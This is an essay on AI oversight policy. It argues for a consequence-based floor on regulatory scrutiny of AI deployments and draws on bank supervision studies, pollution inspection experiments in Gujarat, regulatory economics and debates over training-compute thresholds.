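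Rewarding documentation does more harm when developers can improve the documents without improving anything else. If a convincing safety case required good tests, rewarding the document would largely reward the tests. But developers could always sometimes write a convincing case without good tests, and this is easier now that AI can write the documents.

### Varma's objection

The remaining premise, that reviewers can't reliably infer probability from documents, is the most open to dispute. Varma objected when the FSA decided to focus on high-impact firms regardless of their probability of failure. He wrote that the decision made no sense unless the FSA believed it could not reliably assess that probability.

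Varma meant this as a criticism, but the whole argument depends on his exception. If an overseer could tell that one deployment was a thousand times less likely to fail than another, ignoring the difference would be wasteful. Anyone who wants a floor based on consequence therefore has to show that the available probability estimates are too unreliable to justify going below it.

The estimates can be poor even when the regulator has years of experience and what it regulates is easy to measure. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits US government agencies. The report estimated that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Agencies listed a source as compliant unless they had shown otherwise, so the label often meant only that nobody had found a violation. Some of these violations may have been brief,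 since another early study found 65% of sources in violation, but only 11% of the time.

Reviewers of safety cases presume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. This is better than presuming it safe, but the reviewer's estimate of the risk then depends on how easily a developer with an unsafe system could convince the reviewer, and an AI overseer has few past failures to check its estimates against.

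Varma's objection is much stronger when the evidence doesn't come from the developer. An overseer that has run its own tests, interviewed staff and studied past incidents may have a fairly good idea of the probability, and should use that estimate. But it gets this evidence only after deciding to look closely.

### How informative a polished file has to be

Reviewers only need documents to be reliable enough to outweigh a difference in consequence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the required reliability.

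Suppose deployment A could cause 100 units of harm and has polished documentation, while deployment B could cause 10 units and has poor documentation. Before reading the documentation, the overseer thinks each deployment has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. It also believes that 90% of systems without a serious flaw and 30% of those with one have polished documentation.

Imagine 1,000 systems like these, of which 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. Polished files accompany 30 of the flawed systems and 810 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 840 systems with polished files are flawed, or 3.6%. Poor files accompany the other 70 flawed systems and 90 sound ones, so 70 of those 160 are flawed, or 44%. As a formula:

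chance of a flaw, given a polished file = (chance of a flaw × share of flawed systems with polished files) ÷ share of all systems with polished files

With the numbers above, this is 0.10 × 0.30 ÷ 0.84, which is again 3.6%. Multiplying each chance by the possible harm gives an expected harm of 3.6 for A and 4.4 for B. The overseer should give B more attention, even though A could do ten times as much damage.

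Now suppose that 85% of flawed systems have polished files, perhaps because developers use AI to write them. The answer reverses:

| | 30% of flawed systems have polished files | 85% of flawed systems have polished files |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A is flawed | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Chance that B is flawed | 44% | 14% |
| Expected harm from A | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Expected harm from B | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Which deserves more attention | B | A |

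The two deployments deserve equal attention when about 35% of flawed systems have polished files. Above that, A deserves more. To give B more attention, the overseer doesn't need the exact figure, but it must be fairly confident that the figure is low. If the overseer thinks 30% and 85% are equally likely, it should use the average, 57.5%, which gives an expected harm of 6.6 for A and 3.2 for B.

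Even if the 30% figure is right at first, it may not stay that way. Once developers learn that polished files bring lighter scrutiny, those with flawed systems have the most to gain from polishing, and the figure starts to rise towards 85%. An overseer who, before adopting the rule, measured how informative documents were could be badly wrong a year later.

The gap in consequence can also be much larger than ten to one. If A could do harm of 1,000, its expected harm would be 36 even on the more favourable figures, compared with 4.4 for B. B's expected harm can't exceed 10, whatever is in its file, because the chance of a flaw can't exceed 100%. B could deserve more attention only if a reviewer put A's chance of a flaw below 1%, and reading A's file alone would rarely justify that much confidence.

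### Where scrutiny can change the outcome

Expected harm is still not quite the right thing to compare, because an examination is worth doing only if someone can act on what it finds:

value of an examination = expected harm × chance of finding the flaw × share of the harm that can still be prevented

In the case where 85% of flawed systems have polished files, suppose examiners are equally likely to find a flaw in either deployment. If A's developer has already released the model for public download, nobody can recall the copies, and finding a flaw might prevent only 10% of the harm. If B runs on its developer's own computers, a fix might prevent 90%. Before accounting for the chance of finding the flaw, examining A is then worth 0.95 and examining B about 1.3. The overseer should therefore examine B more closely now, and should have examined A before its release.

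Returns also diminish. The first week spent on A will probably turn up more than the tenth, so at some point another week is better spent on B, even though A is more dangerous. The argument therefore supports a minimum for each tier rather than giving all the staff to the largest deployment. Toronto Centre similarly advises financial supervisors to treat baseline staffing as a minimum and be ready to exceed it at a small firm that looks risky.

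### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation is probably the most influential case for going easier on companies that behave well. A regulator begins with persuasion and, if a company doesn't cooperate, moves up a pyramid of tougher responses. These might run from a warning letter to a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its withdrawal. When the company reforms, the regulator returns to persuasion.

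Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this because companies have mixed motives. Some will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Others want to do the right thing, and a regulator who treats them as crooks can destroy their goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an official's estimate from US price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%.

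Most of the pyramid concerns how a regulator responds to a problem, not how hard it looks for one, so a regulator can examine a company closely and still be friendly. Braithwaite's fieldwork suggests that friendliness can help with close examination. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff, and friendly inspectors learned more than stern ones. A floor based on consequence may also cause less resentment than scrutiny based on suspicion, because the overseer examines every developer in the tier without accusing any of them.

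Ayres and Braithwaite extend the theory to inspection through what they call enforced self-regulation, which looks a lot like a system of safety cases. Each company writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group then enforces the approved rules, and breaking them is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite say regulators should direct scarce resources away from companies with "demonstrably effective" systems of self-regulation and towards those that "play fast and loose".

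This sounds like the regulatory dividend, the FSA's offer of lighter supervision to firms that could show good controls. The difference is in what Ayres and Braithwaite would accept as proof. The regulator would audit the compliance group and make its own spot checks. If managers refused to fix a violation, the head of the group would have to report them or face prosecution. A company would gain nothing just by writing good rules. Ayres and Braithwaite expect some companies to slip in wording that helps them evade the spirit of the law, since company lawyers will study the rules more closely than any official. They admit they have no satisfactory answer to this problem.

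American coal mines already used a version of the scheme. Companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and submitted them for government approval. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. The plan was useful because the government could compare it with what the company had done underground.

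Ayres and Braithwaite also give some weight to consequence. They think voluntary self-regulation suits areas where the threat to the public is not great. Where misconduct could be devastating, they think self-regulation can supplement government control but never completely replace it, which is close to setting a minimum level of government control.

Their approach also depends on the regulator and the company meeting repeatedly, so that the regulator can respond to bad behaviour at the next meeting. They concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company that the regulator will meet only once. A high-consequence AI deployment can pose the same problem even if the overseer and the developer deal with each other for years, because the first failure may do more damage than any later penalty could offset.

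The 1992 book supports its theory mostly with observation and reasoning. As the theory would suggest, a study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, but the data could not show whether these agencies got better results. Braithwaite lists newer supporting studies in a later online summary, also called *Responsive Regulation*. He also argues that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties are involved. If an overseer relaxes because it has come to trust a developer, someone else needs to be able to question that trust.

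### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in which lighter inspection does more than save the regulator's time. He wanted to explain why American companies obeyed pollution rules much of the time when regulators hardly ever punished them. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where officials knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

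*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) explains the model and tests it in a laboratory. The regulator puts companies into two groups. It rarely inspects the first and imposes small fines, and it inspects the second more often and imposes larger ones. If it catches a company in the lenient group breaking the rules, it moves that company to the strict group. A company in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

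In one version of the experiment, the regulator inspects 20% of the lenient group each period and fines violators 50. It inspects half of the strict group and fines violators 300. Complying costs 200 per period. A company that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. Costs in each future period count for 10% less than in the period before.

The expected fine in the strict group is half of 300, or 150, which is less than the cost of complying. A company that looked only one period ahead would break the rules. But by complying, it gets a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the lenient group, where its future costs are lower by about 277 in total. Discounted by one period, this chance is worth:

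0.9 × 0.45 × 277 = about 112

The net cost of complying is therefore 200 − 112 = 88, which is less than 150, so the company complies. Economists call this effect leverage because the prospect of lighter treatment lets a modest fine produce more compliance than it would alone.

This is a good argument against treating every company alike, but in the model the same company breaks the rules whenever it is in the lenient group, because the small risk of a small fine doesn't deter it. It complies only about 31% of the time overall, and it breaks the rules when its current record is best. Companies with very low compliance costs always comply and those with very high costs never do, so the regulator can't tell from membership of the lenient group whether a company is honest or just hasn't been caught lately. That may be tolerable for ordinary pollution, where some compliance is better than none,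 but it would be a bad way to supervise the most dangerous AI deployments.

People responded less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 choices each under different costs and rules. In the version above, the model predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one, but the students complied 11% and 63% of the time. They still responded to the incentive, committing more violations when complying cost more or when they had less chance of leaving the strict group. A company with lawyers and economists might calculate better than a student, but it might also have other reasons to comply.

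Harrington's model also assumes that inspections correctly show whether a company has complied. Suppose the inspector only reads documents, and a company breaking the rules can produce documents as good as a compliant company's. It would then avoid the fine and return to the lenient group just as quickly, so complying would cost 200 and earn nothing. The prospect of lighter inspection strengthens the incentive to comply only if the inspector can tell which companies have complied.

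A minimum inspection rate doesn't have to remove the regulator's leverage. If the regulator inspected half of the companies in both groups and kept the different fines, a company in the strict group would still comply to get back to the smaller fines. Overall, it would comply about 53% of the time instead of 31%. But the regulator would need about 70% more inspections, so it could do this only for a limited number of companies, and consequence is a sensible way to choose them.

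Heyes notes that another economist, Raymond, has questioned how general Harrington's result is. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest another explanation, that regulators may tolerate violations in one area to get compliance in another. Suppose it costs a company 15 to comply with each of two rules, and the largest possible fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator enforces both, the company pays 20 in fines and complies with neither. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation if the company complies with the other rule, the company pays 15 and complies with one. When the costs differ, the company will prefer to comply with the cheaper rule, which may not be the one that prevents more harm. An AI overseer making such a deal would need to know which deployment had the greater consequence and insist on compliance there.

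Responsive regulation and Harrington's model both support rewarding good conduct that the regulator has verified, but neither gives a reason to reward documents for their own sake. Good documents can help an inspector decide what to verify, and a developer earns some credit once an inspector has confirmed that it did what its safety case promised.

### Whether a floor removes the reason to write a good safety case

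If developers get the same minimum scrutiny whatever they write, they may stop trying to write well. A safety team might no longer be able to persuade its managers that careful work on the safety case is worth the effort because it leads to easier supervision. Deep scrutiny can also encourage a company to leave safety to the overseer. An Australian drug company executive told Braithwaite that if the company fudged its research results, finding out was the health department's job and "not our responsibility."

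The developer keeps its most important incentive to write a convincing safety case, because it still needs one to get permission to deploy. A delay of even a few weeks could cost a leading company far more than writing the case. Since the developer has to make the argument itself, it can't leave all the thinking to the overseer. This only works if the overseer is willing to refuse permission. If it eventually approves every deployment, developers will soon work out that they don't need a good argument.

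A clear safety case also makes a deep examination quicker and less annoying. If the developer explains which tests matter most and supplies the data in a usable form, examiners can spend the first week repeating those tests instead of asking for files. They still do the same testing, so the minimum depth of examination doesn't change. Because a poor safety case can add scrutiny beyond that minimum, developers also have a reason to write a good one.

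The overseer can also reward verified conduct above the floor. If a developer reports its own problems, fixes them and passes the overseer's tests, the overseer can end any additional monitoring, impose smaller penalties or publicly credit the company. Credit is easy to give, yet regulators sometimes fail to give it. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline discovered contaminants in two of its nasal sprays and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite they felt terribly discouraged when the FDA issued a press release implying that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

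A developer can also lower its floor by reducing the deployment's consequence. It might start with a few thousand users or withhold the tools that would let a model act on its own. These steps limit the damage if the safety case is wrong, which better writing can't do. Some developers will look for ways to appear smaller without being less dangerous. According to research Heyes cites, polluters have similarly moved their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets to lose.

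Part of the objection remains, because a developer with a large deployment and an adequate safety case gains less from making it excellent than it would if excellence brought lighter scrutiny. Some of the effort lost this way would have gone into better analysis, and the overseer should try to recover that analysis by asking for specific improvements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that consider a system's capabilities throughout its life. An overseer could require the developer to update its case whenever those capabilities change, and check the update against the system. Rewarding an impressive document at launch would give the developer little reason to keep it accurate afterwards.

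## What studies of inspection and bank supervision found

Requiring a minimum depth of scrutiny is worthwhile only if closer scrutiny changes what happens to a company. This is difficult to test because supervisors already spend more time on the companies that worry them. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, compared US banks of the same size and supervisory rating, and found that those that got more supervisory hours were just as likely to be in serious trouble a year later. The extra hours may still have helped, because supervisors often know something worrying about a bank before they change its rating, so the banks that got more hours may have been at greater risk to begin with.

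Researchers therefore look for companies that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their risk.

### Large banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies (companies that own banks) through twelve regional offices, each with its own staff. The district borders date from 1913, and the districts now have very different banks. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. So a bank with $20 billion in assets might be one of the biggest in one district and unremarkable in another.

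Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used these differences. Examiners' time reports from 2006 to 2014 showed that the top five or so banks in each district got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Hirtle and her co-authors matched each top bank with two similar banks from other districts, where they ranked lower. This gave them 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks between 1991 and 2014. The average top bank ranked about fourth in its district, and the average match about eleventh.

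The top banks were less risky. Their share of bad loans was 0.48 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower than at the matched banks, and their earnings varied about 40% less. The gap was widest in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9–10% fall in earnings volatility, which makes a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The top banks grew as fast as the others and were just as profitable, although some earlier research had linked tougher supervision to slower lending.

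The two groups of banks had similar capital ratios, which the rules already cover, but their loans performed differently. Loan performance is harder to regulate with a fixed rule and easier for supervisors to influence by talking to a bank's managers and reading its internal reports.

Bank failures were too rare for the study to analyze, so it used warning signs instead. Newer research, such as *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), looks at failing banks directly. The study's comparison also excluded the very largest banks, because no bank of their size ranks low in another district. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, so the study provides the least evidence about the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The difference in bad loans was only weakly significant, and being a big bank in a small district might make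 a bank safer in ways the matching missed.

### A supervisor that lost its staff

A second study looks at what happens when supervision nearly disappears. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In 1983 the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, a bigger city with better air connections. Most of its supervisors quit rather than move. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, leaving two field agents to watch almost 500 thrifts.

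Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in these five states with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules but still had their supervisors. The thrifts that lost their supervisors raised their risky property investments by as much as 5 percentage points of total assets. Thrifts then had so little capital that modest losses on these investments could bring many of them close to insolvency. The thrifts that lost their supervisors also failed more often, and their failures cost the government's insurance fund more. In the published version, Kandrac and Schlusche attribute the higher cost partly to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts.

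In 1986 the national board sent 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

Texas had an oil bust in the mid-1980s, which could also explain the results. Manela (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a set of discussion slides on the study, notes that a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. To address this, Kandrac and Schlusche looked at commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor. These banks faced the same economy but did not show the same pattern, so the loss of supervisors probably explains it.

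The study is less useful for deciding between moderate and deep scrutiny, because these thrifts went from some supervision to almost none. They had also just gained permission to make riskier investments. But the study does suggest that supervisors matter, because they were most of the staff who quit. Supervisors could judge the quality of a thrift's assets and managers. Examiners, who worked for the national board, mostly checked for technical compliance and could not suggest that a thrift write down a bad loan. Examinations also fell after the move, so the study cannot separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations.

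Other studies have used a bank's distance from its supervisor's office, or size limits for certain reviews, to find differences in supervisory attention that have little to do with risk. These studies also find less volatile income at banks under closer supervision, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Many of the researchers work for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works, but the studies reach similar results using different periods and methods.

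### How the Federal Reserve divides its hours

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend used data on the hours supervisors spent on about 770 bank holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014. The companies with $10 billion or more each received an average of about 6,900 hours a year, the work of three or four full-time supervisors. The smaller companies each received about 314 hours, or roughly two months of one person's time.

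Doubling a bank's size raised its hours by about 94%. Under the Australian attention formula described earlier, doubling a firm's impact raised its attention by only 41%. The Federal Reserve's hours also depended heavily on the rating that supervisors had given the bank:

| Supervisory rating | Hours, compared with a top-rated bank of the same size |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
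| 4 | 5.4 |
| 5 (worst) | 6.4 |

A bank with the worst rating got about as many hours as a top-rated bank seven times its size.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated the effect of supervisory hours using three sources of variation: a bank's rank in its district, how busy the district's other banks kept the staff, and the timing of examinations at small, well-rated banks, which must have one only every two years. They found that doubling a bank's hours cuts its chance of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. The reduction is about 8 points at banks rated 3 or worse.

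The estimate for failure alone is less believable. It implies that doubling the hours cuts the chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, but the average bank's chance was only 0.5%. The estimate may have the right direction, but its size is unreliable.

A bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more supervisory hours to reach the same level of safety. In practice the Federal Reserve gave it almost 10% more, which suggests that supervisors cared disproportionately about trouble at large banks.

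### What other ways of dividing the hours would have done

With this model, Eisenbach and his co-authors simulated different ways of using the staff. The table gives the change in the yearly chance of severe stress, in percentage points. The first and last rows cover only the years affected.

| Change | All banks | Under $10 billion | $10 billion or more | Rated 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
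| Move hours to large banks, as happened after 2008 | +0.88 | +1.10 | −0.12 | +2.38 |
| Ignore ratings | +0.39 | +0.44 | +0.20 | +3.01 |
| Respond more strongly to ratings | −0.17 | −0.22 | +0.01 | −4.36 |
| Reach 2014 staffing by 2007 | −0.78 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −1.54 |

The first row complicates the case for setting depth by consequence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve raised supervision hours at large banks by about 90% and cut them at small banks by more than 20%, after adjusting for bank size and rating. Large banks became slightly safer, but small banks became riskier by a much larger margin, and there were between four and five small banks for every large one. On these figures, the shift in hours did more good than harm only if trouble at a large bank is at least 40 times as harmful as trouble at a small one.

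That is a high bar, but the average large bank in the data had about 55 times the assets of the average small one. When Eisenbach and his co-authors weight each bank by its assets, the two effects nearly cancel, and overall risk rises by 0.02 points. The move therefore achieved almost nothing if harm grows in proportion to size, but it was probably worthwhile if a very large failure also harms other banks and the wider economy. They leave this open because their model measures the chance of trouble at each bank, not the damage to everyone else.

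The second row is the closest these studies come to testing a rule based on consequence alone. If supervisors had ignored ratings, the hours they spent on a bank would have depended much more on its size and hardly at all on its apparent riskiness. The average chance of severe stress would have risen by about 7% in relative terms, and troubled banks would have fared much worse. This is good evidence against a rule that ignores probability altogether. A floor would do less harm, because supervisors could still use the hours above it to respond to bad ratings. Those ratings came from the supervisors' own examinations, not from the banks' documents.

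Hiring earlier would have helped every group in the table, while the other changes mostly move risk from one group to another. Eisenbach and his co-authors estimate that spending 1% more on Federal Reserve supervision would cost $16 million a year and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The savings figure relies on the doubtful estimate for failure, but the savings could be much smaller and still exceed the cost.

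### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

The bank studies had to rely on accidents of geography and staffing, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to run an experiment with the environmental regulator. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. J-PAL's summary of the project, which has the same title, gives the sample as 960 plants.

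The plants that were inspected twice as often complied only slightly more, which is some evidence against the view that more inspection is always better.

Duflo and her co-authors think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In an earlier version of the study, based on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that the regulator imposed serious costs mostly on extreme polluters. Random inspections were less likely to reach these plants, so they cost the average plant only about half as much as normal inspections did. A plant with a moderate violation had little reason to fear an inspection if the regulator was unlikely to do much about the violation.

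The 2018 study then compared the two ways of choosing plants in a simulation that took some of its main inputs from the experiment. Inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This clearly favours informed discretion over a uniform rule. An overseer that spread its staff evenly over every AI deployment would probably waste most of their time.

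Unlike a uniform rule, a floor based on consequence concentrates inspections on a few targets. In Gujarat, such a floor might have picked plants similar to those inspectors chose themselves, since the plant that emits the most is often the one doing the most harm. But any fixed requirement uses up visits that a well-informed inspector could have used better elsewhere. This is a reason to put few deployments in the top tier and leave the overseer plenty of time to use as it chooses.

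The regulator did all this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, which limited how well it could use its discretion. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

### Auditors who work for the company they audit

Plants in Gujarat also hired private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the client by reporting a violation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the same four economists, reports an experiment that tested a different arrangement.

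The experiment changed how audits worked at a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

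The regulator could learn very little from the old reports, even though they came from outside specialists and contained plausible measurements. If it had inspected plants less often when their reports were good, it would have rewarded the plants with the most obliging auditors. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. An overseer who adopted only one, such as paying auditors from a central fund, might get weaker results.

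### What carries over to AI

The findings about auditors probably carry over best to AI, because the conflict of interest has little to do with pollution. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside testers puts them in much the same position. An overseer could assign testers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating a test may be easier than in Gujarat, since a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the testers used. Random assignment would be harder, because few people can test for capabilities such as dangerous biology skills, and some of them may recently have worked for the developer.

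The bank studies make it likely that skilled people with good access reduce risk, but we can learn little from their figures about how much an AI overseer would achieve. An overseer could not easily produce its own figures either. Suppose it examined half of the leading developers twice as deeply as the rest, and this cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5.3% to 3%, as in the bank estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, it would need about 1,200 developer-years of data in each group. With ten developers in each, this would take about 120 years.

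An overseer could study warning signs instead, as Hirtle and her co-authors did with bad loans and volatile earnings. It might count the serious flaws its testers find, or measure how long a developer takes to fix them. The link between bad loans and bank failures is well understood, but nobody has a long enough record to say which warning signs predict an AI catastrophe. Developers would also learn to improve whatever the overseer measured. Hirtle and her co-authors had the same worry about accounting figures, so they checked them against share prices, which are harder for a bank to manipulate. The results were similar but weaker.

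The Gujarat result also applies less well to AI because the risk is harder to measure. Tarullo points out that a regulator can measure how much a factory pollutes but can't observe a bank's risk of failure, and has to use substitutes such as capital. AI is closer to banking, but there is less agreement about which substitutes to use. The Gujarat regulator targeted well despite poor information, but it could learn from each visit which plants were dirtiest, and a new AI overseer will have made few such visits.

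Discretion can go wrong even when supervisors have more experience. In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, who led one of the US bank regulators until February 2025, writes that before the 2008 crisis each supervisory team oversaw one bank with a lot of freedom, and many teams believed their bank was above average. Regulators responded by standardising the work, which made it more consistent but slower. Hsu's essay is an experienced official's opinion rather than a study, but the problem would be hard to avoid with AI, where an overseer may have one team per developer and only a handful of developers to compare.

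An overseer will have little evidence at first, so it should start with a minimum level of scrutiny for the deployments that could do the most harm, and give its staff more discretion as they learn which signs of trouble to trust. It could also closely examine a few randomly chosen deployments below the top tier. Eisenbach and colleagues mention that the Bank of Italy already chooses some of its examinations of smaller banks at random. In Gujarat, random inspections were a poor way to cut pollution, but they helped show how well the regulator was choosing its targets. If an AI overseer's random examinations kept finding serious flaws that its staff had not expected, it would know that their judgement was not yet reliable.

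## Measuring the consequence of an AI deployment

An overseer has to identify the deployments that could do the most harm before setting a minimum level of scrutiny for them. A bank supervisor can start from a bank's liabilities, which show roughly how much money a failure would put at risk. An AI developer's accounts contain no equivalent figure. Two companies could pay the same price for the same model, and one might use it to write advertisements while the other uses it to help run a power grid.

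### The components of consequence

The consequence of a deployment is the harm it could cause if its safeguards failed. An overseer can estimate it by supposing that the safeguards have already failed and asking what would happen next. The answer depends mainly on six things:

| Component | What the overseer asks | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could a failure hurt one person or organisation? | A poor film recommendation | A fatal drug dose |
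| Exposure | How many people could it hurt, including people who never use the system? | The staff of one small firm | Anyone a biological weapon could reach |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm or withdraw the system? | A mistaken card payment | A model that anyone can download |
| Speed | How far does the harm spread before someone can stop it? | A report that a manager reads once a month | An agent that sends a thousand emails a minute |
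| Permissions | What can the system do without asking? | Read a calendar | Move money or change code |
| Reliance | Do people check its work, and could they manage without it? | A second opinion on a scan | The only opinion on a scan |

Thresholds for very serious harm differ. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues concerned events that kill at least 1,000 people. A single cut-off may be enough for deciding whether to block a model, but an overseer dividing staff among many deployments needs a scale with several levels.

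The speed at which harm accumulates matters because it determines how much occurs before anyone can respond. Suppose a flaw in a shopping assistant affects 50,000 users a day and costs each of them $20. The losses reach $3 million if the developer notices after three days and $90 million if it takes three months. The lasting harm could be much smaller, since card companies might refund most of the money, but deaths caused by a deployment can't be reversed.

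Reliance on an AI system can do harm because people may act on its output without checking it, or because they may have no alternative if it stops working. When the Australian insurer HIH collapsed, builders it insured had to stop work. A hospital that had let its radiologists go would have a similar problem if its scan-reading system failed.

Adding up six scores would count some harms twice, because the components overlap. For instance, an agent's permission to move money also makes a severe loss possible. It is probably better to describe the worst plausible failure and estimate its harm to the nearest factor of ten, which is precise enough to choose between a few tiers.

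### Keeping consequence apart from capability and probability

The consequence of a deployment depends on where a model is used as well as on what it can do. The same model has a much higher consequence with administrator rights at an electricity company than on a school laptop with no internet connection. But capability limits how severe the harm can be, which creates a problem for a floor based on consequence. In the sample safety case, the developer argues that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This claim about consequence comes from the developer's own documents, so if the overseer believes it and lowers the floor, documentation is again setting the depth of scrutiny.

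The overseer therefore needs to check such claims itself before relying on them. Until then, it can assume that a new model is at least as capable as the best earlier model of similar size and purpose.

Probability is harder to keep out of a measure of consequence. Suppose one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon. A chatbot with 50 million users has a 99% chance of having at least one such user, and a chatbot with 500 users has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. A successful attack would do the same harm in either case, so the number of users affects only the probability of harm. If the chatbot gives wrong drug doses instead, more users means more victims. An overseer can reasonably include the number of users in the floor for both kinds of harm. The floor leaves out probability because developers' documents are a poor guide to it, but a user count doesn't depend on how well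 the developer writes. The overseer just has to avoid counting the same users again when it later estimates probability separately.

The word "could" in the definition also needs a limit. If it includes everything imaginable, every capable model belongs in the top tier and the tiers are useless. Deciding which scenarios are too far-fetched to include requires a judgement about probability. One workable convention is to assume that the developer's safeguards fail but the rest of the world stays as it is.

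Whether a limit counts as a safeguard can depend on who enforces it. Suppose an agent can spend at most $100 a day. If the developer's own software enforces the limit, a failure might remove it, so the overseer should estimate the harm without it. If the user's bank enforces the limit, it would hold even if the agent and all the developer's software misbehaved, so the overseer can count it as reducing the consequence.

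### Training compute

An overseer can't estimate the consequence of every deployment in detail, so it needs proxies to find the ones that warrant a proper estimate. The proxy AI laws use most is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It loosely tracks capability, since training with the same methods and more computation usually produces a more capable model.

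The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the state must consider when it reviews the definitions in its frontier AI law. These include whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two because a developer plans its training runs in advance and knows roughly how large they will be.

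Outsiders have had much more trouble estimating training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on social media that many of the models took far less than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

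Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that this was about 100 times below the level of leading frontier models, which would put them at roughly 10²⁷. That estimate may be right for the very largest models, but it would be at least ten times too high for most of this year's Claude models.

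McCandlish has clarified that the disclosed figure covers all of training, including the later stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Still, California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the National Law Review explains, so some models that advanced the frontier this year fell below the legal threshold.

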